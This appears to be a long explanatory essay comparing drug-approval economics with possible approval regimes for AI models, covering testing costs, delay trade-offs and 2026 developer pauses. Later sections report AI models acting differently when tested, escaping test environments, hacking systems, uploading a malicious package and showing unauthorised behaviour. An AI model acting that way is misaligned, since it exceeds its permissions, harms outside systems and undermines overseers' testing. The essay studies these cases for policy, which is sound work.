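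Scannell credits genetics for much of the change. Researchers can now identify small groups of patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build laboratory models that predict fairly well which treatments will help them. But drugs for rare diseases have fewer potential patients, and the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. Under Eroom's law, a drug for 5,000 people counts the same as one for five million, so the improvement in drugs per dollar overstates the improvement for patients.

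Later evidence suggests a halt in the decline more than a recovery. Scannell told Lubroth that the figure had "bumped around flat" since 2010. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that efficiency had stabilised. It estimated current costs at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and attributed the lack of lasting improvement to failures late in development.

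One series still shows costs rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that large companies spent $1.19 billion per late-stage drug in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, a rise of about 5.5% a year. Deloitte follows about 20 of the biggest firms, while Eroom's law covers the whole industry. Big firms often owe their size to past successes that they can't repeat, so Scannell warns that their results tend to worsen over time even when the industry's do not.

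The halt is hard to explain if complicated trials were driving up costs, since Markey and colleagues found that complexity kept rising during the same decade. It is easier to reconcile with the cautious-regulator explanation, because the FDA may accept smaller trials for rare diseases. Companies' move towards those diseases could have lowered the evidence needed per drug even though the general standard stayed the same.

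### How much approval standards can explain

When several causes each multiply a cost, their shares of the increase should be measured in doublings. An 80-fold increase is about 6.3 doublings, so a cause that doubled the cost of developing a drug would account for about 16% of the increase. Stricter approval standards would account for half only if they had made drugs about nine times as expensive to develop.

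By a rough calculation from Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, using the formula above, the work up to the end of Phase 3 costs about $818 million per approved drug. If the FDA abolished Phase 3, approved every drug that now enters it and kept its review times unchanged, the cost would fall about 2.9-fold, to about $285 million. On the doubling scale, that fall is about a quarter of the increase since 1950. If the FDA abolished all human trials, the cost would fall about 35-fold, to $23 million. That fall is about four-fifths of the increase on the same scale.

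The range is wide because it depends on what companies would do if trials weren't required. The upper figure greatly overestimates what the rules cost, since companies tested drugs on people before 1962 and would still have to persuade doctors and insurers today. The lower figure could be too high, because companies would run some Phase 3 trials voluntarily, or too low, because approval standards also affect animal studies and earlier phases, which the calculation leaves unchanged.

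Approval standards therefore probably account for a substantial minority of the growth in development costs, much of it from the demand for proof of efficacy after 1962. The documented contribution of newer requirements is small. This overall estimate is a judgement, because the 1962 law applied to every new drug in the country at once and left no comparable group of American drugs under the old rules. The causes are also hard to separate because they affect the same trials. A company that tests an antidepressant on 1,470 people per group instead of 95 may be trying to satisfy the FDA, insurers and its own sales staff together, and its accounts will show only the total cost.

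## Does the drug comparison hold for AI models?

Approval standards probably made drugs more expensive to develop. Whether they would do the same for AI depends on how closely testing a model resembles testing a drug. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar proposal in October 2026. Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). But AI companies could be required to prove that their products are safe without spending as much as drug companies do.

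### What approval regulation requires

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison in detail. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before taking a further step, usually selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. President Biden's 2023 reporting order falls outside this definition because it did not make release depend on approval. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal from the same year could not block one.

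When a regulator can veto a product, the company runs more experiments, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect for itself. The company will also need approval for its next product, which gives it a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the main cost of such a system is the experiments, not the agency's decision.

They also describe the conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can tell what the product is and who is responsible for it. Researchers know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can estimate how often each will happen. Trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists, so they are hard to hide.

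### Where the fit is weak

An approved drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model keeps changing as its developer updates it and customers retrain it or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so the regulator has to decide which ones create a new product. Evaluation costs depend heavily on that decision. Suppose a full evaluation costs $2 million and a rerun of the automated tests costs $0.2 million. A flagship model with 11 updates in a year would cost $4.2 million to evaluate if the updates needed only the rerun, but $24 million if each counted as a new model.

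Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the greatest obstacle. Nobody can estimate the probability of some possible harms, and nobody has yet imagined some others. They compare red teaming to the stress tests regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Such tests cover only the scenarios their designers thought of.

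AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* goes further, arguing that if developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' errors, a government certificate would give a false sense of security. This would be a good objection to a guarantee of perfect safety, which the FDA doesn't offer. It approves drugs with known side effects when it judges that the benefits are greater. The harder problem is that an AI regulator can't make that judgment about risks nobody knows how to measure.

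A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and run it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. They also think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because a model built under weak rules in one country can do harm in others.

Their other main concern is enforcement. A developer can test a model privately, and outsiders may never learn the results. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need so much computing. Even the FDA has trouble making companies complete follow-up studies. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do them.

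Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, and they take no position on whether its benefits in medicine have outweighed its drawbacks. They point out that the 1906 drug law let the government remove products from the market, and that the power to block new drugs came only later, after better science and a crisis. Registration and incident reporting could similarly help AI regulators learn what to measure before they get the power to block a release, but a catastrophe could happen while they are still learning.

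### The case for an FDA-like body

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable to the comparison. Drawing on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review, it compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and finds the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommends requiring developers to prove a model safe, with outside audits, before selling it. The institute acknowledges that compliance would be expensive and might favour large companies, and that rules designed for medical devices, which have narrow uses, would still miss some of the models' risks.

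The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is much weaker than the one he described then.

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky argues for compulsory testing on economic grounds. A company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but still concedes much of the case against the FDA, citing the long decline in new drugs per research dollar and naming regulators' growing aversion to risk as a key cause.

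The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) praises the FDA for a different reason, arguing that its great strength is making companies produce information. The drug industry was largely opaque before the FDA existed. Now companies run studies and hand over their records, the agency adds its own analysis, and much of this information becomes public. Doctors and insurers can then refuse a drug that the agency should not have approved.

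The AI Now Institute admits that more documentation would make AI development more expensive, but it would also give outside auditors and companies that build on a model records to start from. The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications, such as a hiring tool, better than the general-purpose models underneath them, because nobody knows all of those models' uses in advance.

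### The drivers of drug costs compared

The competition that new drugs face from effective older drugs applies only partly to AI models. A developer can release a model without showing that it is safer than its rivals. Customers may insist on a better model, but that raises the cost of training, not of safety evaluation.

The effect could still appear in uplift studies. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without a model and 50% succeed with one. By the sample-size formula for drug trials, a study needs about 36 people per group to detect that difference. If a later model raises the success rate to 80%, the study needs only about seven per group, although the formula is rough for such small groups. But testing whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one takes about 385 people per group if the success rates are 60% and 50%. Comparing a model with no model can therefore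 get cheaper as models improve, but comparing it with its predecessor gets more expensive when each improvement is small.

Recruiting and following patients takes up much of a drug trial, and most AI tests don't require it. A developer can test thousands of copies of a model at the same time. Drug trials go through phases partly to protect the participants, but a simulated test puts no patients at risk, so a developer can also run different kinds of test at once.

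But copying a model doesn't shorten a single long run. With enough chips, a developer can finish 3,000 one-day runs in a day, but a test of what an agent does over a month still takes a month. Some drug harms also appear only after long use. Javorsky recounts that when Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, she knew of nerve problems in patients who had taken it for more than 18 months. If problems in models also take that long to appear, developers will need long tests or careful monitoring after release.

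Testing whether people can misuse a model can cost at least as much as a drug trial. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician's blog post, considers criminal groups that could each spend about $1 million on getting dangerous help from a model. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such groups would succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts by comparable groups, all of which failed. At $1 million each, those attempts would cost $3 billion, which the physician puts at roughly 100 times the cost of a late-stage drug trial.

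This calculation probably overstates what a sensible test would cost. The physician estimates that only about 1,000 such groups exist. A developer could also use AI agents or volunteers for many of the attempts. The post mentions an online game in which players have spent over a million sessions trying to get past a model's safeguards. But even 3,000 failed attempts would not establish that a release was safe. If one group in 10,000 found a way past the safeguards and published it, every other group could copy it, whereas one patient's side effect doesn't spread to other patients.

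Of the factors that drive up drug development costs, high failure rates have the weakest counterpart in AI. A drug company pays for nearly 12 candidates for each one that reaches the market. AI developers sometimes hold back a finished model. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised concerns about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions, according to IT之家. If developers released nine of every ten models they fully evaluated, failures would add only about 11% to the evaluation cost per released model, while releasing half would double it. Developers can often retrain a faulty model or strengthen its safeguards, but they then have to pay for another round of tests.

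The cost of capital barely matters over such short periods. At the 11% annual rate used for drugs, tying up $100 million in training spending for 60 days adds about $1.8 million. The much longer wait in drug development more than doubles the cost of early research.

Lost sales matter much more for AI models than for drugs, because a new model usually replaces the old one within about a year. If the successor arrives on schedule, a 60-day delay shortens a one-year sales period by about a sixth, compared with less than 2% for a ten-year period. If the rules delay every model equally, the successor also comes later and each model keeps its full sales period. The developer then loses mainly because its income arrives later, though users also wait longer for every improvement.

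Paperwork has the clearest counterpart in AI, because a regulator that can't observe private tests has to rely on documents or inspectors. Bank regulators use both extensively. Carpenter and Ezell report that American regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of indicators from each institution every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. If an agency could block their releases, AI developers would also have the same reason as drug companies to collect data that nobody has asked for yet.

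Much of the regulatory cost of drugs since 1962 has come from proving that they work, which current AI safety rules don't require of models. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to require evidence of a system's benefits as well as its harms. This could be much more expensive for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because the regulator would have to choose which of the model's many uses to test.

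### Other differences that affect the cost

A drug has a short list of approved uses, and the FDA and the company agree in advance on what a trial will measure. They can also use a surrogate end point, an early sign used to predict the result that matters, as tumour shrinkage is used to predict longer survival. A model's score on a virology exam is used in a similar way in AI testing, but nobody has enough experience of catastrophic harm to know how well such scores predict it. Developers therefore have to run several kinds of test for each danger.

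Unlike drugs, models also sometimes act differently because someone is testing them. Drug trials aren't designed to deal with people who want to use the product to harm others, but an AI safety test has to allow for attackers who study the safeguards and change their methods. A developer may therefore have to test an old model again after someone finds a new attack.

Other differences make AI testing cheaper. A developer can repeat a test on exactly the same model and examine the model's internal activity. It can also find out sooner whether its testing methods worked, because releases are frequent. Anthropic replaced its September flagship in November, whereas a drug company may wait years for that feedback. But frequent releases also use up test sets faster.

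### Which drug findings carry over

The dollar figures and the growth rate of drug costs do not apply to AI, because they depend on long trials and many failed candidates. The finding that companies do extra work to satisfy a cautious regulator probably does apply, if the regulator can block a release. The warning about efficacy probably applies too. Requiring developers to prove a new kind of claim could add far more cost than requiring another safety report.

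Other parts of the comparison remain open, and data from developers could settle them.

| Open question | Data needed | Result that would resemble drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Do models need long observation? | How long after release each serious problem appeared, and whether a longer test would have revealed it | Many problems appear only after months of use |
| Will failures become a major cost? | How many fully evaluated models developers shelve or rework | Developers release only a small share |
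| Is paperwork growing without much benefit? | Staff hours per document, who requested it and what decisions it changed | Hours keep rising, but the documents rarely change a decision |
| Will human studies dominate the bill? | Number of participants and total cost of uplift studies for each generation | Studies need more people each time, and AI agents can't replace them |

A government could require developers to report these figures without taking the power to block a release. It would need figures from several generations to tell whether each model cost more to evaluate than the last.

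## Harm from delay against harm from early release

Delaying a product does harm if it is sound but can save lives if it is flawed, and regulators rarely know which it is when they have to decide. Economists have tried since the early 1970s to measure the harm from delaying drugs and the harm from releasing them too early, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI models.

### Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 drug law

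Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the Kefauver-Harris amendments was the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is highly critical of the agency. Peltzman found that an average of 42 drugs based on never-before-sold compounds reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, such as new combinations of old compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94.

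To estimate how much of the fall in new drugs was due to the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. Projected forward, the model predicted that companies would have kept introducing drugs at about the old rate without the law, so he attributed nearly all of the shortfall to it.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they actually pay. Suppose a million people buy a drug for $10, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $10 to $30. The average buyer gains $10, so the surplus is $10 million. He estimated the surplus patients lost on drugs that never arrived and subtracted what they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. The saving was small, because ineffective drugs seemed to make up about the same share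 of new drugs before and after the law.

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, puts the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. It adds that weaker competition between drugs raised prices, costing consumers another $50 million a year.

The law probably did not cause the whole decline. The number of new drugs had peaked around 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no equivalent law at the time, though the fall there was less steep. A model based on market size would not account for any of these factors.

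Peltzman's dollar figure also depends on measuring a drug's value by its sales. Another article in Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject this premise. If doctors keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work, its sales count as a benefit to patients, and taking it off the market counts as a loss. Congress had required proof of efficacy because it doubted that doctors could tell which drugs worked. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs than that it cost patients $300 million a year.

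### The drug lag between Britain and the United States

Comparing two countries over the same years avoids some of these problems. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the pharmacologist William Wardell did this for the decade after the law and found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. This delay in a stricter country became known as the drug lag, and it was especially long for heart disease drugs. Between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure, while several reached British patients.

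According to the economics reference site Econlib, Wardell also estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, reached the United States five years later than Britain. The estimate depends on how many people would have switched to nitrazepam and how many of them would have survived as a result, and nobody could observe either number.

Britain got new drugs earlier than the United States, and Wardell concluded that they had poisoned more people there, as one would expect with more of them on sale. He did not think Britain had lost much by allowing ineffective drugs. On his evidence, the American safety review prevented some harm, but the added requirement to prove efficacy is harder to defend.

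The lag lasted for decades. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was still 1.9 years ahead on average, and that the gap did not narrow between the first and second halves of the period. The British lead was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs, but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to how many patients it hurt, which depends on the disease and on whether an older drug worked nearly as well.

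Critics of the FDA also point to off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a disease it wasn't approved for. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* combines this evidence with the comparisons over time and between countries and concludes that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". But a drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review for its original use. If off-label prescribing works well, that is an argument against requiring proof of efficacy for every use, but shows little about what would happen without safety testing.

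### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which delay prevented harm. Its American distributor applied for approval in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for better evidence of safety. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors linked it to birth defects in late 1961. Thousands of European babies were born with severe deformities, compared with about 17 in the United States, where the distributor had given out samples for trials.

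Kelsey used the safety powers of the 1938 law, so her case supports reviewing a drug's safety before it goes on sale. It can't show that the efficacy requirement of 1962 did more good than harm. Peltzman measured the effect of the 1962 law, so his critics and supporters are often arguing about different laws.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows the harm that early release can cause. The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for longer than 18 months. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

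More time before approval would probably have helped only if companies had used it for much longer or larger trials. In a trial published in 2000, after Vioxx was approved, patients taking it had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and Vioxx stayed on sale for another four years. A quicker response to that trial could have prevented much of the harm without delaying any drug.

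### Approval thresholds that depend on the disease

Single cases can't settle how cautious a regulator should be, because there are examples of harm from both delay and early release. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the right level of caution for each disease by choosing the trial size and standard of proof that together minimise the expected harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the details of the method.

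A trial's result can be summarized by one number, Z, which measures how much better the patients on the drug did than the others. Z averages zero if the drug is useless and d if it works, where d is larger for bigger trials. In both cases, Z varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator approves the drug if Z is above a cutoff, usually 1.96, which lets through 2.5% of useless drugs.

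Two harms are at stake. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with their disease. Let r be the harm per patient of a wrong rejection divided by the harm per patient of a wrong approval. If half of all drugs that reach a trial work, minimising the expected harm for a trial of a given size leads to

**cutoff = d/2 − ln(r)/d**

A deadlier disease raises r and lowers the cutoff. Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. They added deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They gave the side effects of treatment a severity of 0.07.

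Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so r is about 10. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.83. The cutoff is then 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6, so roughly 28% of useless drugs would pass.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
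| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| *Usual standard* | | | *2.5%* |

A standard that approves 28% of useless drugs can still be worth using for pancreatic cancer. If 50 of 100 candidate drugs work, the usual standard would approve about 40 of the good drugs and one useless one. With trials of the same size, the looser standard would approve 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. That is nine more good drugs and 13 more useless ones, but approving a good drug matters about ten times as much as approving a useless one.

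The best standard was looser than the FDA's for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Isakov and colleagues give a range of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer in the published version. So the FDA can be too cautious for some patients and too lax for others.

The method also counts the harm from delay. Each additional patient in each group postpones an effective drug, and that delay does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting the drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group therefore does 4% as much harm as a wrong rejection, which is why the trials in the table are smaller for deadlier diseases.

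These results depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the looser standard for pancreatic cancer would let in about two more good drugs per 100 and 23 more useless ones, which would do more harm than good. Under that assumption, the best error rate for trials of the same size would be about 8.5%. A looser standard might itself lower the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to submit weak ones. The method also assumes the same side effects for every disease, although a new cancer drug can be much more toxic than a new diabetes drug.

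### When another day of testing is worth it

A similar calculation can guide the decision to release an AI model. Another day of testing is worth it when

**p × q × H > B**

A developer should test a model for another day if p × q × H is greater than B. Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, q is the chance that the day's testing would find the flaw in time if it exists, H is the harm this would avoid, and B is the benefit lost by waiting a day. If p is 2%, q is 5% and H is $10 billion, the expected harm avoided is 0.02 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $10 million, so the developer should keep testing if B is less than $10 million.

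Each day of testing that finds no flaw makes a flaw less likely, so the value of waiting another day falls. Suppose B is $5 million and q stays at 5%. After 14 days without a finding, p has fallen from 2% to just under 1%, another day is worth slightly less than $5 million, and the developer should stop waiting. By then the delay has cost $70 million, whereas the most expensive test suite in the earlier projection cost $990,000 per model. D, the cost of delay, can therefore easily exceed everything else in the cost identity.

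The cost of delay can also grow without any change in the testing. If the next model is twice as useful and could do twice as much harm, B rises to $10 million and H to $20 billion. The rule still gives a delay of 14 days, but that delay now costs $140 million.

Counting one day at a time can mislead when a test gives no result until it ends. In a month-long test of an agent, q might be zero for the first 29 days, and a developer following the rule would stop on the first. The developer should compare the cost of the whole month's delay with the value of the complete test's chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 60%, the test is worth $120 million, which justifies running it if B is $3 million a day but not if B is $5 million.

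Waiting can also be useful when the developer runs no tests. Amodei argues that developers can reduce the chance of disaster by what they do, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. A company that spends two weeks repairing a model's safeguards lowers p directly. The rule undervalues such a delay because it counts only what tests find.

### Catastrophic harm and rival releases

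A large enough H dominates the calculation. If a flaw could do $10 trillion of damage and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the model has it, another day is worth $50 million at the same q. But nobody can measure such a small chance. If the true figure could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the day is worth between $5 million and $500 million, so the decision depends on a guess about the probability.

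How long to test a model before release depends largely on whether the harm from releasing it early can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it when problems appear, which limits the harm from flaws that emerge gradually. It cannot recall published weights, or a pathogen that someone made with the model's help. Disagreements about how long to test are often mainly about how likely irreversible harm is.

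Even a huge H doesn't justify testing forever, because once the testers have run out of good ideas, q is close to zero and another day of testing is worth almost nothing. If the remaining risk still exceeds the model's benefits, more tests of the same kind won't change that, so the developer needs better safeguards or should not release the model.

Waiting prevents less harm when competitors are about to release similar models. If 60% of the harm would happen anyway, a day of delay otherwise worth $10 million is worth only $4 million. This matters most for dangers that all strong models share, such as skill at cyberattacks, and less for a flaw in one company's training, which a rival's model may not have.

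Competition also affects B, in opposite directions for the public and the developer. A delay harms users less when they can switch to a rival's model, but it harms the developer more because it loses those customers. The developer will therefore tend to stop testing earlier than the public would want. If all the developers waited together, none would lose customers to the others, and the wait would prevent more harm. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed such a joint pause at an OpenAI staff meeting in September 2026, and notes that rivals may find it hard to agree.

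### The case against waiting

Critics of approval before release can argue that delay harms patients, as Peltzman and Wardell did. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and holding back a model postpones the treatment by 30 days, about 8,200 more people would die. These deaths would be as irreversible as any that the delay prevented. The Covid vaccines that regulators cleared quickly in 2020 show how valuable a few months can be.

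Delay can also weaken security. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If defenders have to wait for a new model while attackers use a rival developer's, flaws the defenders would have repaired remain unfixed longer.

The medical argument is strong against a long halt to AI development, but much weaker against a few more weeks of testing on one model. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, and a new treatment still has to go through years of trials. If only a tenth of the delay reached patients, the 8,200 deaths in the example would fall to about 820. The security argument is harder to dismiss, because defenders can use a better model on the day it comes out. A developer could partly address this by giving trusted defenders the model early, which would lower B while testing continued.

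Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That is a fair objection to measuring B by the promised cures. The cures are forecasts, as are the catastrophes weighed against them, whereas Wardell could at least list drugs that British doctors were already prescribing.

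### The case for more time

Outside testers say developers have cut their testing windows from weeks to days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's latest models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said it took two months to find some of the model's dangerous abilities. If that is typical, a developer that ends testing after a few days gives up some of its best chances of finding a flaw.

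OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This could explain part of the change, since software can now run in a day tests that once took a team several weeks. The explanation is less convincing for abilities that testers find only after they become familiar with a model.

The testers also depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Those who ask for another week may worry about being left out next time, and a group refused access has no findings to publish. Published findings therefore likely understate what testers would have found with more time, though nobody knows by how much.

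### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers have sometimes chosen to wait without a legal order. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited concern over the Hugging Face incident and over early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

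A second pause followed within three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause began after a research model gained limited internet access.

During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

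This is the clearest case of evaluation preventing a release that the developer considered unsafe. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was worth its cost, because OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the harm or of the lost revenue. The company was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reported. Pausing training could have freed chips for customers, so the pause may have cost the company less than it would have in a month with less demand.

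On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

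Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in this business because American developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. The models already on sale are unaffected, so customers lose out only if the next model arrives six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

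These decisions were all voluntary, and their timing suggests that public pressure played a part. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's interest in slowing down came after resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents that had escaped their test environments. Four decisions by two companies are too few to show that developers will wait when waiting is expensive and nobody is watching.

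### Harm done before release

The rule for another day of testing wrongly assumes that an unreleased model is harmless. In 2026, AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked the Hugging Face platform, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library for the Python programming language (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

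Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing group Apollo Research, argues that checking a model at release is too late to prevent this kind of harm, because by then the developer has trained and tested the model and often let staff use it for weeks. Drug trials can also injure volunteers, but an untested drug in a laboratory doesn't reach people on its own.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such checks could prevent harm that a release review would miss, but they would add to the cost per model. A developer might have to stop a training run while reviewers read the evidence, leaving thousands of expensive chips idle.

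The calculation should also include the risk from testing itself. If each day of testing causes an expected $2 million of harm to outsiders, the $10 million day in the earlier example is worth only $8 million. Developers can reduce that risk by sealing off the test environment, and OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access. But sealing a model off may also make it harder to find, before release, a flaw that appears only on real websites.

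## What held down the time and cost of drug approval

A regulator can make approval cheaper by deciding faster on the evidence it receives or by accepting evidence that costs less to produce. Faster decisions reduce the cost of capital and the time patients wait. Cheaper evidence can save much more money, because trials account for most of the cash spent.

| Design | Began | Shortened the review | Made evidence cheaper |
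|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated applications for generic drugs | 1969 | No | Yes |
| Company fees tied to review deadlines | 1992 | Yes | No |
| Accelerated approval on early signs of benefit | 1992 | No | Yes |
| Priority for generics with few competitors | 2017 | Yes | No |
| Overlapping work on Covid vaccines | 2020 | Yes | Slightly |
| RECOVERY, a large simple trial of Covid treatments | 2020 | No | Yes |
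| One pivotal trial as the default | 2026 | No | Yes |

### Reusing evidence for generic drugs

After Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962, the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 and banned those that failed the new test. It then had to decide what to require of companies that wanted to copy the successful drugs once their patents expired. New trials would have been expensive, and some patients would have received a placebo instead of a drug already known to work. So in 1969 the FDA introduced an abbreviated application that required no clinical trials (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*).

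The shortcut covered only drugs from before 1962. A company copying a newer drug had to file the same kind of application as the drug's inventor, and reportedly more than 100 newer drugs with expired patents had no generic competitor. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 extended the shortcut to newer drugs. The maker of a copy has to prove bioequivalence, meaning that its product has the same active ingredient and the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. A small study in healthy volunteers is usually enough.

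Generics saved American buyers $445 billion in 2023, according to the industry's trade association. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to the original manufacturers, so the figure doesn't measure how much testing was avoided under the law. Approving copies with less testing probably adds little risk, because doctors have usually prescribed the original for years before a copy appears. The method works only if the copy is the same drug in every way that matters to the body.

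In return, makers of new drugs got back some of the patent time they lost to trials and review. The law restores all the review time but only half the testing time, so a company whose patent runs through six years of trials and one year of review can recover four of the seven years. No extension can exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of protection after approval, and these and similar caps limited more than half of the extensions that Hemphill and Sampat studied. So drugs that need long trials still tend to have less time on the market without competition, which gives companies a reason to avoid diseases such as Alzheimer's.

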